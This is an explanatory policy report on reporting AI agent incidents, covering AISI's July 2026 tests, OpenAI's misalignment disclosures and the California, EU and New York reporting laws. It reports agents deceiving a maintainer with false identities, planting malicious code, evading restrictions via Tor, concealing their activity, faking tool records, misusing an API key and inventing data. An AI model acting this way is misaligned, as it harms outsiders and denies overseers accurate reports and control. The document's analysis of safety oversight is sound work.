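When several firms' agents use the same model, their agreement on an alert is a poor safeguard against a false one. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents that shared a model. At that correlation, ten agents provide only about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68)).

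An exchange can reduce these risks by sending alerts as information to check, not as instructions for agents to carry out. Each alert should show who issued it, what evidence supports it and whether anyone else has confirmed it. Until an alert is confirmed, recipients can take steps that are easy to undo, such as holding back a package for an hour. Any correction should go to everyone who received the original alert.

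An exchange may not need to check every alert thoroughly, which would be slow and expensive. One version of Xie's filter fully checked uncertain claims only when they came from agents that influence many others. It kept the error out of the final result in 93 per cent of runs, compared with 94 per cent for a version that checked all uncertain claims, and used about half as much text processing as that version. An exchange could similarly spend most of its effort on alerts that would make many firms act at once.

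## What an incident report should contain and what developers publish

Preventing a failure from recurring requires an explanation of its cause, which takes much more evidence than an alert that only has to help its recipients protect themselves. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a way to organise the search for the cause. They took the idea from aviation and other dangerous industries, where investigators trace the chain of causes back from an accident instead of stopping at the last mistake.

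### Three kinds of cause

System factors are features that an agent has before anyone gives it a task. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the scaffold and the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer adds to every use). In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI thought that several training changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause this. Even OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis, so an outsider without the training records had little chance of finding the cause.

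Contextual factors are specific to the task. The instructions may be ambiguous, the agent may lack information, or a tool may be faulty or give the agent too much power. For example, a customer service agent normally looks up a person's orders before giving advice. If the order system limits how often the agent can query it, the agent may give generic advice instead, even though the model is the same.

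Cognitive errors are flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They come last in the chain of causes, and system and contextual factors make them more likely. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, a scaffold that failed to filter the text is a system factor, and the agent's decision to obey the text is a cognitive error. The firm using the agent can block the page within minutes, and the developer can improve the filter. A report that lists only "prompt injection" as the cause doesn't help either of them much.

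The categories overlap. For instance, a badly designed reward is part of the system but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and advise investigators to use whichever category leads to a useful fix.

To test these explanations, investigators need activity logs, which are the most direct evidence of what the agent read and did. They also need documentation of how the developer trained and instructed the system, and access to the system so they can run the task again with one condition changed. Finally, they need information about the agent's tools, which can show, for example, that a program was out of date or that the agent had permissions it didn't need.

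The logs should include the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Public incident databases usually lack this text because companies contribute voluntarily and it can be sensitive. The chain of thought can also be misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide the cheating, and Anthropic put too much trust in what Mythos 5 had written.

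Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a report should include from what developers and deploying firms should keep for investigators who ask. A hospital that receives a report needs to know whether its own agent is at risk, and it can usually tell without reading thousands of pages of another company's logs.

### Seventeen fields describing the agent

*Beyond Predictable Paths*, which combines the views of 23 experts, gives a more detailed scheme. Its two lead authors, Anastasia Pustozerova and Kathrin Grosse, wrote it with input from the experts, who seem to be its 23 other authors. Each expert contributed within their specialism and did not necessarily endorse every part. The paper describes no survey or vote, so the scheme is better read as a list of informed suggestions than as evidence of consensus.

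The scheme has 17 fields. Six describe the agent and the steps that led to the incident, including its messages, its reasoning and the data it read or changed. Seven cover what the agent could do, such as its tools, its permissions and the person or agent that gave it the task. The other four describe how several agents were organised and what they sent one another.

Several fields come in pairs, one for what the designers allowed and one for what happened. A company may require an employee to approve every change an agent makes to its software, but if the employee approves each change without reading it, the agent has far more autonomy in practice than on paper. A list of an agent's available tools would likewise be a poor guide to which ones mattered in an incident, since research on Android phones found that apps often request more permissions than they use.

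The chain of delegation matters because an agent may act with a user's permissions or with its own. If an agent deletes a file for a user who had no right to delete it, the fault may lie in how the company manages identities. If the user did have that right, investigators have to look for another cause.

Some of this evidence disappears unless the software saves it immediately. For example, text that an attacker inserts into an agent's working context may exist only while the agent is running. Other evidence survives but is hard to use. A log may record where on a web page the agent clicked, but an investigator needs to know that it clicked "approve". Researchers call this the semantic gap, and the experts list it as an open problem.

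They also leave open which fields should be compulsory. Complete records can contain more than recipients are able to read. METR and Redwood, for example, had to rely on an AI model to review most of the Hugging Face transcripts. Many readers could start checking their own systems from a report that gave only the model and its version, the harness, the tools the agent used and a plain account of what it did.

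The scheme covers attacks on agents, so it treats the agent as the victim. The experts suggest that the same description could also be used when an agent does the harm, and they mention the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches. But the 17 fields describe only the agent, so a report on such a breach would also need to include whom the agent affected, who notified them and how the operator responded.

### A record of AISI's tests in July 2026

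AISI's July tests are a good case for trying this out because AISI published an unusually full account. It was comparing an old and a new simulated network on which agents practise breaking into computers. Seven models made 122 attempts. AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber requests because it wanted to measure the most they could do.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions that went beyond the test. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name.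 The maintainer refused the code.

The agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI's security staff noticed the Tor traffic on the morning of 28 July. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had already gone on for three days.

The table below combines the experts' fields with the other details a case like this requires. AISI lists all 19 actions in a separate technical report, so the last column covers only its public summary.

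| Field | What AISI and Anthropic disclosed | Empty in AISI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos 5 took 17 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 | Exact versions and the harness |
| Task | Solve a cybersecurity challenge; some instructions were misconfigured | The instructions themselves |
| Available tools | Open internet access from an isolated virtual machine | A full list with versions |
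| Tools used | GitHub, Tor and a file-transfer service | The sequence of commands |
| Autonomy | The agent worked over many steps by itself, with no explicit ban on deceiving people | None |
| Identity | Several false identities that the agent invented | The account names |
| Messages between agents | One agent left public offers to collaborate, and later agents reused its accounts | The text of the messages |
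| Reasoning | Mixed evidence on whether the agent thought the people were real | The chain of thought |
| Harm | None found, though some actions had limited real-world effects | Details of those effects |
| Notification | AISI told GitHub before publishing and contacted other affected parties | The date of each notice |
| Repairs | Stricter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable | Completion dates |

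AISI can reasonably leave the account names and malicious messages out of a public summary. The instructions are more useful to other testers, who could check similar challenges for the misconfiguration that led the agent to believe no solution existed within the rules. The misconfiguration was not the only cause, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

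The empty reasoning field matters because the choice of remedy depends on what the agent believed. If it mistook real people for characters in a simulation, testers might solve much of the problem by making the difference clearer. Anthropic's review of 23 October found that telling the model it was dealing with real people did little to stop it, which counts against that explanation. But the model might have taken that statement for part of the exercise too, so the result doesn't settle what it believed. It does suggest that other testers shouldn't rely on a warning in the instructions. No one could have learned this from logs alone, because it required running the model again under changed conditions.

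AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. This cause doesn't clearly fit any of Ezell and colleagues' three. An aviation scheme they describe has a separate level for such organisational decisions. A report on an agent should have one too, since other testers can learn at least as much from AISI's decision as from the agent's.

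### OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's October review

OpenAI published rules for its own incident reports after outsiders disclosed a case that it had not made public. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for disclosing misalignment.

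OpenAI argued that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, by which it means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with reporting duties. But the article agrees that there was no clear standard, because posts on a dormant wiki don't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

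The company released OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with its first six reports. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether the behaviour affected anyone outside the company. They also decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

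| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may require notice to outsiders or a wider safety review | None |

OpenAI confirmed that the Hugging Face breach would have gone into the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach presumably would have too. Cases that involve other organisations can take longer because of legal and security obligations, according to Mint's *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI misalignment*. Those obligations are a fair reason to delay a public report, but the framework still needs a separate target for privately warning any organisation whose systems an agent has breached.

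OpenAI's criteria favour cases that teach something new. These cases include new ways for models to act without permission, work together or evade oversight, and failures that cast doubt on a safeguard or contradict a published safety assessment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures*. OpenAI is also willing to publish before it can explain the behaviour or prevent it from recurring. The company described its previous disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour*.

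In one of the first six cases, a model was asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. It found an exposed API key, a code that gives software access to an online service, and used it without permission. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that the model still could not find the figures, so it invented some and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. Someone who checked only the answer would have discovered the invented figures but not the unauthorized use of the key.

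Another model had to list lakes larger than five million square metres. It worked out the correct answer with a short program, but the task also required it to cite a source from its browser. The model uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. It would have received full marks on an ordinary test of accuracy. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the citation requirement and the freedom to upload files were both contextual factors.

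OpenAI discovered both cases on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and published them 114 days later. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates what appears to be the lake case to October 2025, which would mean OpenAI took more than six months to notice it. If the 12-day target had applied from the day of discovery, the public would have heard in June instead of September. Even then, most of the delay in the lake case would have come before discovery, and only better monitoring could have shortened that part.

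OpenAI's first reports give the date of discovery, the setting and the model's actions, and in at least one case the number of examples found. These details are enough for another developer to look for similar behaviour in its own models, even though some reports identify the model only as unreleased. Gulf News says a report on a serious failure should also explain how it happened, whom it affected, which safeguards failed and what OpenAI changed afterwards. Under the new policy, OpenAI may publish a first report before it has all the answers, which seems right as long as it follows up later.

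Anthropic's October review is that kind of later account. It appeared 87 days after AISI detected the activity, which would be far too late for a first warning. But AISI had already published the main facts in early August, so other testers could act on them while Anthropic ran its experiments. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same for the lake case.

OpenAI hopes to work out more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until then, its own staff decide which cases to make public. It is also preparing a way to report to the US government.

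### How complete public reports are

Manifold Security's ledger of 59 public incidents, which gives a median delay of 70 days, also records what each disclosure contained. Only about 14 disclosures (24 per cent) gave a full root cause, and about 7 (12 per cent) gave the exact model and version.

The missing model versions are probably the more immediate problem for firms that use agents. If a report names only the developer, a bank has to either restrict every agent built on that company's models or wait for more information. Developers could easily supply the version, although it would mean less to outsiders when the model is unreleased. Victims such as Hugging Face often can't supply it.

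A full root cause is a more demanding standard. AISI listed several causes within about a week but was still investigating how much the agent understood, and readers might disagree about whether that counts as a full explanation. A low figure may also reflect companies that published early and meant to add more, as OpenAI's framework encourages.

Manifold is a security vendor, and its customers have more reason to buy protection if developers seem slow and secretive. Its ledger covers only public cases, so the percentages measure only what appears in public reports. Developers may know much more about the same incidents and share it privately.

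AISI published ten days after the first unsanctioned action, which shows that developers can report faster than the median. Publishing quickly was easier for AISI because it was running the test itself and exists partly to publish such findings. Still, a company that monitors its agents and has decided in advance who may approve a report should be able to come much closer to ten days than to seventy.

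### Why case counts are not rates

OpenAI warned that its six reports are not evidence of how often models misbehave, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour*. The same is true of every collection of selected cases. In one report, OpenAI counted 27 task summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions. A reader can't tell whether that fault is common or very rare without knowing how many summaries OpenAI checked.

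Report counts can even make the more careful developer look worse. Suppose two developers each have 100 failures in a million runs. One detects 50 and publishes 10, while the other detects 5 and publishes them all. The first appears to have twice as many failures, although its agents are just as reliable and it detects ten times as many of their failures. If journalists or regulators rank developers by the number of reports, they give every developer a reason to search less thoroughly for failures.

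Selecting cases for novelty adds another distortion. Researchers learn little about how a known failure arises from its hundredth example, so a developer may not publish that example. But customers would want to know if the failure had become ten times as common since the last model.

AISI did publish the number of runs. Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (about 3 per cent). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

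Even these figures don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the filters, allowed internet access and, in some runs, given misleading instructions. Some agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent and a single cause could produce several failures. To estimate the ordinary failure rate, a developer would have to review a random sample of ordinary work in a consistent way and publish the number of cases checked as well as the number of failures. The sample would have to come from users' logs, which raises the problem of privacy.

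### Private logs and attacks on the reporting process

An agent that handles someone's email reads messages from people who never agreed to share anything with its developer. A complete log of the agent's failure would include those messages and any passwords or medical details in them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends keeping detailed logs but notes that European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Nobody has yet worked out in depth how to balance detailed logging with this requirement.

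User settings also restrict what developers can search. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened, and then to check whether the chatbot had caused it. The search covers only users whose settings allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. Failures that mostly affect other users would be easy to miss, and a business that handles confidential material has good reason not to allow this use of its data.

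Tests pose fewer privacy problems because they usually contain no customers' data. OpenAI's first six reports all came from training or evaluation. Privacy may partly explain why there is much more public information about failures in laboratories than in offices and hospitals, though developers also watch their own tests more closely.

Publishing categories instead of free text is one way to protect users. A report might state that an agent with access to email leaked data after a prompt injection, without describing the emails. The experts point to VERIS, an existing framework for recording security incidents this way. The categories must be broad enough that several reports fall into each. If only one hospital in a country uses a certain agent, a report that gives the agent, the country and the type of organisation also identifies the hospital.

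Publishing only aggregate figures offers more protection, but someone can defeat it with false reports. For example, an exchange might release the average loss from a type of incident once five companies have reported one. A company that files four invented reports can wait for a competitor to file the fifth, then calculate the competitor's loss from the average and its own four figures. The exchange can prevent this only by verifying who is reporting and whether the incident took place.

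Attackers might also provoke an incident on purpose, because a company required to report it might have to reveal confidential information. An attacker who knows which events trigger a report could design an attack that avoids them. If a company uses an agent to write its reports, someone could trick the agent into including confidential material.

The agent under investigation may also be able to change the evidence. AISI's agent rewrote its public activity when a person became suspicious, and some agents in the Hugging Face tests faked tool records. Logs should go to a system that the agent cannot alter, and investigators should compare them with records kept by others, such as GitHub.

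Much of this supports Ezell and colleagues' proposal to give other firms a short report and reserve the sensitive records for investigators. That works only if investigators have a right to request those records, rather than depending on the developer's invitation as METR and Redwood did.

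## Reporting required by law: California, the European Union and New York

California, the European Union and New York have each passed a law that requires developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to an authority. Without such a law, developers would share this information only by choice. New York's requirements had not yet taken effect when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI notified the EU of the breach, while California officials decided that their state's law did not cover it.

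The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold. Its current wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

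The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply, and the Code sets deadlines that the Act leaves open.

| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | As in California |
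| Reportable incident | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters); harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control; deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | As in California |
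| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | 72 hours from establishing, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours as in California |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | An office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour notice as in California |
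| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public records law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Published | Anonymised annual summary from 1 January 2027 | No regular public report | Anonymised annual summary from 1 January 2028 |
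| In force | 1 January 2026 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Under SB 53, California can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report, but the law sets no penalty if they don't. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, summarizes New York's penalties. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's new office will share enforcement with the state's attorney general.

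The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. OpenAI therefore had reporting duties in July 2026 that the Commission could not yet punish it for ignoring. Some coverage is misleading about this timing, such as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, which says that the Act "kicks in on August 2". In New York, the whole *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the State Senate's official text.

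Under both state laws, a developer only has to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and say whether it involved internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to include the model's version or the cause. The EU's Code calls for more, including the model involved, the chain of events and, eventually, the root cause.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

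SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk partly matches what happened at Hugging Face. It includes cyberattacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. But there must be a risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The breach caused no harm on that scale. OpenAI arguably did lose control of its agents, but loss of control, like interference with a model's weights, is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

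The remaining clause covers deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its three conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a July commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must have done so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet the first two conditions but was least likely to meet the third.

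The evidence of deception has grown since they wrote. In August, METR and Redwood reported that some agents had faked tool records, although the cases they found were small tests. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply either, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. So the result depends mainly on the meaning of "materially increased catastrophic risk". A narrow reading would exclude the attack as too far removed from a disaster, since it hurt nobody and did limited damage, while a broader reading would include it because hundreds of agents attacking a company without instructions showed how a disaster might begin. SB 53 gives the broader reading some support, since it provides that courts should interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

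California's officials took the narrow view. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". An office spokesperson told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement identifies which condition the breach failed to meet. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so he answered without much of the public evidence about deception.

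New York's law would probably give the same result once it takes effect, because its definition is identical to California's. The legislature's original version was wider. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* explains that it covered incidents in which a model acted without a user's request or escaped human control, if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author said that this could include events that had not yet led to harm. The Hugging Face breach would have been much more likely to qualify under that version, which did not require proof that the agents deceived OpenAI.

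Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so the breach fits the EU Act's definition of a serious incident poorly unless it seriously harmed property or infringed someone's fundamental rights. It fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches much better, because that includes cyberattacks. But the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the Code can't override that exclusion. Most of the attacking agents ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

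There is an exception for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI didn't intend to test its agents on anyone's real systems, so it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that, for this reason, experts think the Act does not apply. It also cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), in which a Commission official says the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

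OpenAI's notice to the European Commission doesn't show that the law required one, because companies also report voluntarily. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before their incidents became public. By October, according to Hardwareluxx, the Commission had found no violation, but it considered the companies' voluntary information inadequate and had asked for details of their security, outside evaluations and monitoring.

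Even if all three laws had covered the breach and been in force, their deadlines would have made little difference. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and told the public the next day. The deadline would have been 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU's Code and 4 August in California. Most of the delay came before OpenAI made that link, and the deadlines would not have shortened it.

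A confidential report to California would also have reached fewer of the people who needed it. The state may pass incident reports to its governor and legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but SB 53 does not mention other developers or victims as recipients. If OpenAI had told only the state, Anthropic might have had no reason to search its own tests until an anonymised summary appeared in January 2027. The incident-reporting sections of the California and New York laws also do not require a developer to warn the organisation its agent has broken into, although other laws on data breaches may.

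### GovAI's seven recommendations

On 18 September 2026, the research organisation GovAI published Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Kara observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, companies and government testers, even though reporting laws already existed. He makes seven recommendations to close the gaps.

He would require developers to report near misses. Three of the four kinds of incident in the state laws involve actual harm, so a serious attempt that fails usually doesn't count. In AISI's tests, for example, the malicious code may have stayed out of a public project only because the maintainer refused it.

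Kara also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In the EU, this would remove the doubt about whether models not yet on the market are covered. The state laws already cover internal use in principle, but their definitions exclude most of what goes wrong there. Developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. SB 53's provision for passing reports to other authorities doesn't cover these summaries, while New York's does. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because information from internal use is probably what national security officials would most want.

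Kara recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. METR and Redwood could examine the Hugging Face breach only on OpenAI's terms, and the EU does not require an outside investigation. Kara also asks for more reliable attribution of attacks, since a victim such as Hugging Face may not be able to tell whose agent attacked it.

Another recommendation is to specify which data developers must preserve. SB 53 requires them to keep unredacted versions of certain documents for five years but has no comparable rule for an agent's logs. This gap matters most when a problem is discovered late, as happened with the Medicare portal.

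The brief proposes trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. These protect companies that report in good faith from some of the legal consequences, and aviation has long experience with them. SB 53 penalises companies that fail to report but offers no such protection to those that do. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the breach after OpenAI voluntarily disclosed it. He had good reason to investigate, but doing so may make other companies less willing to disclose voluntarily.

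Finally, Kara wants developers to plan how to fix a failure, authorities to check that they do it, and the whole industry to receive the lessons. Neither state law requires a repair plan in an incident report. The EU requires information about corrective measures but doesn't ensure that other developers learn about them. Of the seven recommendations, this one would do the most to make reports lead to safer agents, but it also requires the most skilled staff at the authorities that receive reports.

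### The case for narrow duties

The Frontier Model Forum would keep the reporting of near misses voluntary. It argues that broad or vague triggers make serious reports hard to find and reports hard to compare, that early deadlines make reports unreliable, and that companies share less if sharing can lead to a reporting duty. It recommends specific triggers based on evidence about harms and developed with the companies that will have to report.

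How many reports a broad duty would produce depends on its wording. Manifold's ledger holds only 59 public cases. A duty would bring out cases that companies have kept private, but a small team could read even ten times as many as the ledger holds. A requirement to report any unexpected behaviour would produce far more. An authority could easily handle reports on Anthropic's four known break-ins, but nobody would read the 9.2 million transcripts the company's wider search flagged. The Forum is right that a broad trigger can bury serious reports, but a law can cover near misses without requiring companies to report everything a filter flags.

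The EU's unclear definition of a reportable incident has already made the outcomes of three OpenAI cases hard to compare, as the Forum predicted. OpenAI notified the Commission about Hugging Face. A Commission spokesman confirmed to ABC Color that it also sent an incident report about its agents' posts on the German wiki. But it filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, and OpenAI may have had a sound reason to treat this case differently.

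A narrow definition can also be unclear. California's clause on deception would cover few incidents, yet lawyers can dispute most of its wording. Arnold and Llerena add that a company may need an investigation to learn whether a model deceived it or whether catastrophic risk has increased. A report is meant to start that investigation, so it makes little sense to require the answer beforehand.

Early reports have been unreliable about causes, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's were in July, but both companies had the basic facts early enough for others to act. The state laws require only those facts and let a developer file an amended report later, so the Forum's objection is not a strong argument against them. Their weakness is that amending is optional, so a mistaken first report can stay on file. The EU's Code handles this better because signatories send an initial report, update it at least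 every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Although Arnold and Llerena criticize weak laws, they would allow more relaxed deadlines for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that companies can concentrate on repairs. A simple notice would be enough at first. That seems reasonable for reports to a government, but victims need to hear sooner.

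The claim that reporting duties discourage sharing is the hardest to test, because nobody has published a count of what companies withheld. Under the state laws, a duty to report begins when a developer discovers an incident, whether or not it tells anyone else. Sharing could still create legal trouble, because a message to competitors might prove when a developer knew enough for New York's 72-hour reporting period to begin. The simplest remedy is to bar authorities from using material from a recognised exchange to prove this, though they would then lose some evidence against companies that report late.

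Public disclosures continued after the Commission's powers began in August 2026. OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment six weeks later. But public pressure had grown over the same period, so this is weak evidence about the law's effect. Arnold and Llerena also point out a disadvantage of voluntary disclosure that is missing from the Forum's argument. Companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than companies that stay quiet. A duty that applies to every developer reduces that disadvantage.

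OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, but in August 2026 it asked the state to widen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information.

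Those words would be a better trigger for reports than the present definition because they describe what the agent did. A company wouldn't have to prove deception or predict a catastrophe. The words would cover the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's incidents, and "could" might bring in some failed attempts. They would probably miss agents that merely posted on a public wiki or left notes for each other inside OpenAI, even though those notes were the earliest warning of the July attack. The proposal as Engadget quotes it is also about monitoring, rather than a duty to tell the state what the monitoring finds.

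California can't easily make this change without new legislation. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of frontier models and developers, which determine who must report, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident. New York's office can make rules, and its annual report must include any changes it recommends to the law, though the first report isn't due until 2028.

Outsiders also cannot tell how well the current duty works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The official register lists the first summary of incidents, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, as due on 1 January 2027. If it contains very few cases, that could mean that little went wrong, that the definition excluded most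 of what did, or that companies failed to report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 as a first step towards better evidence and says that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Open-weight models and ordinary agents

All these duties fall on companies that train very large models. Matias and Zhang, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab, argue that the duties therefore miss much of the risk from agents. The computing power used in training doesn't show what an agent can reach once someone connects it to a bank account or a hospital's records. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, the setting in which it works and the tools it can use.

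They worry more about the University of Toronto's experimental worm than about the Hugging Face breach, because the worm ran on a model that anyone can download. If someone released such a worm and its model had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the model's developer wouldn't have to report the incident under either state law. SB 53 only encourages frontier developers to report incidents with smaller models. The developer of a larger open-weight model would have to report the incident, but only after discovering it, and the developer can't see what happens on other people's machines. Neither state law requires the worm's victims to report anything.

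Ordinary agents are already common. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Meta's Muse agents, released in September, quickly gained more than four million users. If one of these agents deletes a firm's files, the firm may be the only party that knows.

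The Forum's first objection would become valid if the state laws were extended to every business with an agent. An office that had to read reports about every misdirected email from millions of agents would be too overloaded to be useful. Reporting duties make more sense for agents that can do serious damage, such as those that control equipment or move large sums of money. The EU already does something similar by placing duties on firms that deploy high-risk systems, although the Act's requirements phase in until 2028.

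For everyone else, Matias and Zhang want reporting to be cheap and to follow common standards. They also want rules on conflicts of interest, since the company that investigates an incident may have reasons to play it down. California's SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, so a hospital or a small business could file a report. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from frontier developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

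## A government-backed centre: the planned AI-ISAC in the United States

Under the laws in California, New York and the EU, developers send incident reports to officials, and other companies learn little of their contents. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is meant to pass information between companies. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called for an ISAC for AI. As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have launched it.

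### How an ISAC works

Most ISACs serve one industry, such as banking, water or health care. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026) describes a new one for US communications companies. It is a nonprofit whose first board consists of the security chiefs of the eight founding companies. An executive director runs the daily work.

Members tell the centre about attacks and weaknesses they have found. Its analysts compare the reports, remove the name of any company that wants to stay anonymous and send alerts to members. A bank can then warn its competitors about a new phishing method without revealing that the method deceived its own staff.

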